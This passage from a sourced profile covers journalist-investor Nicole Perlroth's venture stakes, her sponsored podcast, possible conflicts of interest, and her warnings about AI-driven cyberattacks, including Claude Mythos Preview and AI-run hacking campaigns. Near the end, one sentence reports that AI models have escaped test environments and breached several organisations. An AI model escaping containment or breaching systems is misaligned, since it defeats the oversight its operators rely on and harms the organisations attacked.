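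Ballistic Ventures invests only in young cybersecurity companies. Its founders set it up in late 2021 and expected to raise $300 million for their first fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity VC firm Ballistic Ventures announces new fund, first investments* (2022). Its leaders included Ted Schlein, a long-standing investor at Kleiner Perkins, and Kevin Mandia, whose company Mandiant had investigated the break-in at The Times and exposed Unit 61398. Mandia, Perlroth's most important source of evidence on Chinese hacking, had thus become her business partner. Ballistic did not exist when she wrote her articles on that hacking, and nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced them.

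Perlroth advised Ballistic in its early days and became a venture partner there in June 2024. Venture partners help a firm find and support companies, usually without being full partners. By then she had personally advised and invested in more than a dozen security start-ups, and she kept Silver Buckshot going. Her public voice was a large part of what she brought to Ballistic, which wanted her to help founders stand out from competitors and break through "industry noise". Schlein praised her "close-knit network and award-winning storytelling".

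The table lists some of the companies the two investors have backed. Ballistic published its own list in 2024. The Silver Buckshot entries, which come from the commercial databases Fundable and PipeSeed, are less certain.

| Company | What it sells | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Alethea | Software that detects disinformation campaigns | Ballistic |
| Veza | Control over who can reach which company data | Ballistic |
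| AuthMind | Detection of stolen or misused logins | Ballistic, Silver Buckshot |
| WitnessAI | Monitoring of how employees use AI tools | Ballistic, Silver Buckshot |
| Sublime Security | Protection against malicious email | Silver Buckshot |

### Rubrik and the podcast

In March 2025 Perlroth also became "Chief Cyber Raconteur" at Rubrik, a company that helps businesses back up their data and recover it after an attack. In that role she hosted Rubrik's nine-episode documentary podcast, *To Catch a Thief: China's Rise to Cyber Supremacy*. It follows China's hackers from when Americans thought them polite and mediocre to their recent break-ins at companies that run American infrastructure. A second season of six episodes, about North Korea, followed in 2026.

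Rubrik acknowledges that much of the China material was not new and that Perlroth had covered many of the events for The Times. The podcast joined them into one story and brought in people who had been there. She recorded the last episode in front of an audience at the New York Stock Exchange. Her guests included David Barboza, whose email the 2012 intruders had searched, Rob Joyce, who had once run the NSA's hacking unit, and Easterly, who had appointed Perlroth to the CISA committee.

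So did Bipul Sinha, Rubrik's chief executive. Rubrik filled the room with chief information officers and heads of security, who decide whether to buy products like Rubrik's. The company said its purpose was to help them understand the threat and find a way forward, and Sinha argued that businesses must become "digitally resilient", which Rubrik sells products to achieve. A sponsor that sells recovery from cyberattacks has a reason to prefer alarming stories about them, and the host was on its staff. That does not make the podcast's history wrong. Rubrik's part in it was public, and the guests had first-hand knowledge that few other programmes could have assembled.

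Perlroth also guest lectures at Stanford's business school and teaches an online MasterClass course on cyberwarfare with Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, and Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA.

### Overlapping interests

There is a good case for a career like this. Perlroth spent ten years learning how break-ins happen and which experts to trust, which is useful knowledge for an agency or a start-up. In her book, she asked governments and software companies to change what they do, and she could press for those changes more directly from inside than from a newspaper. Investors also help decide which defences get built, and those who put their own money into a company at least show that they believe in it.

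The difficulty is that listeners may still think of her as a reporter. Her biographies list The Times first, and a former reporter's recommendation is persuasive because reporters are not supposed to profit from the companies they mention.

Alethea's software, Artemis, for example, searches social media and obscure forums for coordinated false stories so a business can respond before they spread. Schlein and Mandia led the company's first large funding round, worth $10 million, for Ballistic, according to Alethea (2022). Axios' *AI disinfo detection startup raises $20M* (2024) reports that Ballistic also took part in a second round of $20 million.

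Speaking at Stanford in March 2026, Perlroth named Alethea, in which her firm had invested, and Blackbird as specialists in detecting disinformation campaigns. The written account from Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative introduces her as a "cyber investor" but doesn't mention her connection to Alethea. It is a summary, so she may have disclosed the connection on stage. Her remarks were also not simply advertising, since she named two companies and complained that such tools were largely out of reach for anyone but big corporations and rich institutions.

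A press release from Alethea (2024) is an earlier and clearer case. In it, Perlroth called the company's product "the world's preeminent disinformation detection platform" and said that buying such protection had become "a strategic imperative" for large companies. The release identifies her as a former New York Times journalist and the founding partner of Silver Buckshot. It names Ballistic as an investor in Alethea but omits that she had been a venture partner at Ballistic since June. It also does not disclose whether Silver Buckshot owned a stake. Readers could easily have thought her praise was independent.

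CISA's *Subcommittee Fact Sheet* (2024) lists both Perlroth and Schlein as members of the CISA committee's communications group, whose chairman, Dave DeWalt, ran another security investment firm. In October 2024 the group recommended that CISA explore technology to "identify and counteract damaging counter narratives". Alethea sells technology of roughly that kind. The bylaws forbade members to use their position to seek business, or to use confidential information for private gain. There is no sign that anyone broke those rules. The published recommendation named no product, and neither Perlroth nor Schlein is on the attendance list for the meeting that approved it. Members were also expected under the bylaws to speak for their organisation or industry, so the government knew it was taking advice from people with commercial interests. But the public list of members from July 2024 described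 Perlroth only as a "Cybersecurity Journalist" and former Times reporter, a month after Ballistic had announced her promotion.

The same caution applies to the biographies that overstate what her reporting achieved. Veza was a Ballistic company, and DTEX, another security company, lists her on its leadership pages.

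## Public statements on AI and cyberattacks

Since 2025 Perlroth has repeatedly warned about cyberattacks that use AI, while investing in companies that sell AI defences. She made her main statements in a conference keynote in August 2025, a talk at Stanford in March 2026 and a podcast interview that May.

### The Black Hat keynote

Perlroth gave one of the five keynotes, "The New Frontline: Cyber on the Precipice", at Black Hat, a large annual security conference in Las Vegas, on 7 August 2025. Black Hat (2025) described her as the founding partner of Silver Buckshot Ventures. According to Gonzales (2025), in *Former New York Times Cyber Reporter Issues Chilling Warning at Black Hat*, she said that "the threats are being automated by AI and deployed at scale". She added that the question was not whether defenders could stop them but "if we even have the courage to try".

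In part of the talk, Perlroth recounted attacks she had covered or lived through, from the break-in at The Times to the hacks of Sony and the Democratic National Committee. Each made the front pages and then dropped out of the news. She argued that the industry had wrongly treated them as isolated cases rather than warnings, and that America's adversaries had been watching how it responded.

She said that hackers were already using AI to identify a victim's most important systems and write convincing phishing messages, and that some groups were training chatbots to pressure victims as much as possible during ransom negotiations. She also said that defenders were falling behind and that AI models such as Anthropic's Claude were winning hacking competitions. Most of these claims were about the present, so later events can confirm them only as a trend.

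Perlroth urged the security industry to set red lines and protect what matters most. Gonzales does not report where Perlroth would draw them, so the proposal is hard to judge. "We can still steer AI," she said, but she warned that little time was left. She took some hope from new tools that spot deepfakes in real time, check suppliers at scale and bring better security to businesses that can't afford much of it.

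In an interview at the same conference, Garrett Hamilton asked her what she wanted the next five years of security to look like. She replied that she was terrified of fully automated, large-scale zero-day attacks, and also said that most breaches still resulted from basic failures, according to SecuritySenses' *Why the Biggest Breaches Still Come Down to the Basics*. A security vendor published this paraphrase about a year later, so her exact words are uncertain.

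### The Stanford talk

At Stanford's business school on 3 March 2026, a student moderator asked Perlroth whether AI was also helping defenders. She said hackers had the advantage for now, according to Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative. She said AI was starting to find weaknesses much faster than people could and was automating much of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation. Experts had been telling companies for years to look for vulnerabilities and use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. With AI, she said, "there's no more room for human error".

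She also said that Saudi buyers would pay $10 million for a really good iPhone zero-day, more than three times the top offer around the time of her book. She is the only source for this figure. If it is right, the best exploits were still scarce in early 2026, regardless of how AI was affecting the supply of ordinary ones.

She warned company founders about "vibe-coding", the practice of having an AI write software from a plain description. "Every time you introduce new code, you're widening an attack surface," she said, and attackers who scan for mistakes can now exploit some of them in less than a second. She recommended tools such as Semgrep, which checks code for security problems as someone writes it. She was most positive about using AI to check suppliers, and called it "a godsend" for that purpose. Companies have usually done these checks about once a year, but AI agents can do them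 continuously.

Yet Perlroth considered disinformation the most immediate and destabilising threat, because AI makes influence campaigns cheaper and more effective. She worried about what ordinary people would do "when someone decides they don't like us", and thought such campaigns could become a form of censorship. The published account contains no evidence for ranking disinformation above attacks on hospitals or power grids, and she had a financial interest in the subject through Ballistic's stake in Alethea.

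The moderator also asked about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had insisted that nobody use its technology to watch US citizens or to run autonomous weapons. More than 160 people at Google had signed a letter saying that the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). According to Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative, the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

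Perlroth said, "Good for Anthropic for taking a stand on mass surveillance." She noted approvingly that the company had been "very specific in saying we're not ready" to use autonomous weapons. The account does not include her view on whether such weapons would ever be acceptable. She also credited Anthropic with creating "market pressure around security".

Perlroth doubted that one company's principles would slow the industry much, because government contracts and commercial incentives encourage companies to move quickly. "The money is winning the day right now with AI," she said, adding, "I don't see anyone in this administration talking thoughtfully about regulation." She hoped there were "some adults in the room" but did not say what rules she wanted. By late April, the administration and Anthropic were talking again because officials feared what the company's newest model could do, according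 to KQED's *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026).

### The interview about Claude Mythos Preview

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that both Anthropic's own tests and independent ones pointed to significant advances. The model's discoveries include a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Fortune (2026). OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

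On 4 May Perlroth released a 76-minute interview with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, as a special episode of her Rubrik podcast, *To Catch a Thief* (2025). According to the producers' description of the episode, Carlini said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in some of the world's best-defended software with very little human help, and that it had already broken into most of the operating systems in use.

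Carlini works for the company that makes the model, which gives him a reason to stress its power. But he had already shown publicly what an earlier, weaker Anthropic model could do. Alex Stamos, a security expert who lectures at Stanford, told KQED about a 23-year-old flaw that the earlier model found in Linux, the software at the core of every Android phone and billions of other devices. Stamos thought government hackers in the United States, China and Russia had probably searched the same code and missed the flaw.

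Perlroth mainly asked questions. She pressed Carlini on the decision to hold Mythos back, and said that unauthorised users might already have reached it. Schappert (2026) had discussed the breach ten days earlier in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, but Perlroth was right to raise it, because withholding a model protects nobody if outsiders can get in. She also asked whether researchers with early access would become targets for state-sponsored hackers, a natural concern given that she had watched hackers search her colleagues' email.

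Perlroth and Carlini discussed what happens when such skills spread beyond intelligence agencies and expert freelancers, and whether defenders can regain the advantage. The description also refers to an "imminent zero-day surge" and a world where "almost anything can be hacked", without attributing either phrase to them. Rubrik, the sponsor, went further on the podcast's web page, *North Korea Didn't Invade. It Logged In*, which presents resilience and recovery as "the only strategy left". Rubrik sells recovery products. Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing on the opposite assumption, that companies could find and fix many of the flaws before attackers found them.

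### Later statements and the open letter

Perlroth returned to the podcast on 9 June with the season on North Korea. On its web page she describes herself as travelling the world to warn of a possible "cataclysmic, cascading cyberattack". The early episodes cover a less dramatic threat, North Koreans who take remote jobs at American companies under false names. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how one such group used AI at every stage. Its members used it to make up faces for their applications, disguise themselves in video interviews and help with the coding in three or four jobs at once. This supports what Perlroth said at Stanford about AI and impersonation, and shows that attackers can do a lot of harm without a zero-day.

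On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others published an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. Early coverage, including CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, reported more than 100 signatories, and SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130. Only organisations could sign, so Perlroth could not have signed in her own name. It is unclear whether Ballistic, Silver Buckshot or Rubrik signed.

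OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* overlaps with Perlroth's earlier statements. It warns that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and asks AI and security companies to help hospitals and water utilities that cannot afford strong defences. Perlroth had similarly worried about people whom the new tools would not reach. The letter also asks governments for money, coordination and wider access to defensive AI, but it does not call for the regulation of AI companies that she had found missing in Washington.

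Perlroth has no known public position on AI systems escaping human control, although *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that AI models have escaped test environments and breached several organisations.

### How the predictions have held up

Perlroth's claim that AI was automating attacks has held up well. In November 2025 Google reported at least five families of malware that used AI to alter themselves and hide from defenders (Geller, 2025, *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to run most of a spying campaign with little human direction. Anthropic said the hackers had tried to enter about thirty organisations, succeeded in only a few, and relied mostly on ordinary, widely available tools. The campaign was strong evidence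 of automation, but not of large-scale automated zero-day attacks, so SecuritySenses goes too far in treating it as proof that Perlroth's five-year fear had come true within weeks.

Her description of ransomware also seems more accurate than it did in March. According to Cluley in *Smashing Security podcast #475*, researchers have since documented JadePuffer, an attack that an AI agent carried out by itself and the first of its kind. One case does not show how common such attacks are. But Jones (2026) reported in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* that by September both state-linked and criminal groups were using automation and AI agents to find victims and get past traditional defences.

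The surge in zero-days is less certain. In March 2026 Stamos, Kevin Mandia and another security leader said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Mandia is Perlroth's colleague at Ballistic, so his agreement is not independent support. In June an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses was months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). The agencies therefore did not think the danger had fully arrived.

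The best evidence for a surge is the number of flaws that Mythos found. Anthropic counted thousands of serious ones, according to Fortune, and Stamos told KQED that earlier efforts had found only dozens or hundreds. The count is the company's own, though the independent tests that IAPS mentions also point to progress in finding and exploiting flaws. The count indicates what attackers could do with such a model, but it isn't evidence that they have done it. An AI that is good at exploiting flaws also makes known, unrepaired flaws more dangerous, even if it finds no new ones.

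Whether attackers have the advantage depends partly on who has the best models. Stamos told KQED in April that the leading companies' models were six to twelve months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. An attacker who uses a leading company's model leaves records that the police can obtain. Once open-weight models catch up, attackers will be able to work without leaving such records. On this view, defenders temporarily had better tools than attackers when Perlroth interviewed Carlini, but could benefit only by fixing the flaws those tools found.

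### The case for established controls

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, doubted that Mythos changed much. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Fortune, adding that companies already left many of them unfixed. This is a good objection to the idea that finding flaws was the main difficulty. It is less reassuring about the danger, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and a model good at writing exploits could make more of those flaws usable.

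The broader case against alarm is that familiar precautions still work. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites several experts who said that established security controls and policy choices could largely contain the threat from AI agents. An AI-run attack must still get past a login, and it can do less damage on a network where each account has access only to what it needs. A campaign known as Storm-2949, which Microsoft disclosed in 2026, supports this. The attackers used no malware, according to SecuritySenses. They took over one person's account and used overly broad permissions to move through a company's cloud systems.

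Perlroth largely agrees, at least in her less dramatic statements. She told Hamilton that basic security decides most breaches, and much of her practical advice at Stanford was to check the basics more often. This also answers part of Rob Graham's criticism that her book paid too much attention to zero-days. She disagrees with the sceptics mostly about time. In an interview for *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026), Steve Wallin of IBM argued that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks made proactive security and recovery more urgent. Even the two months between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry were too short for many organisations. If AI shortens that time to days or hours, the same controls will protect a company that can update its systems at once, but not a hospital that has to keep old equipment running.
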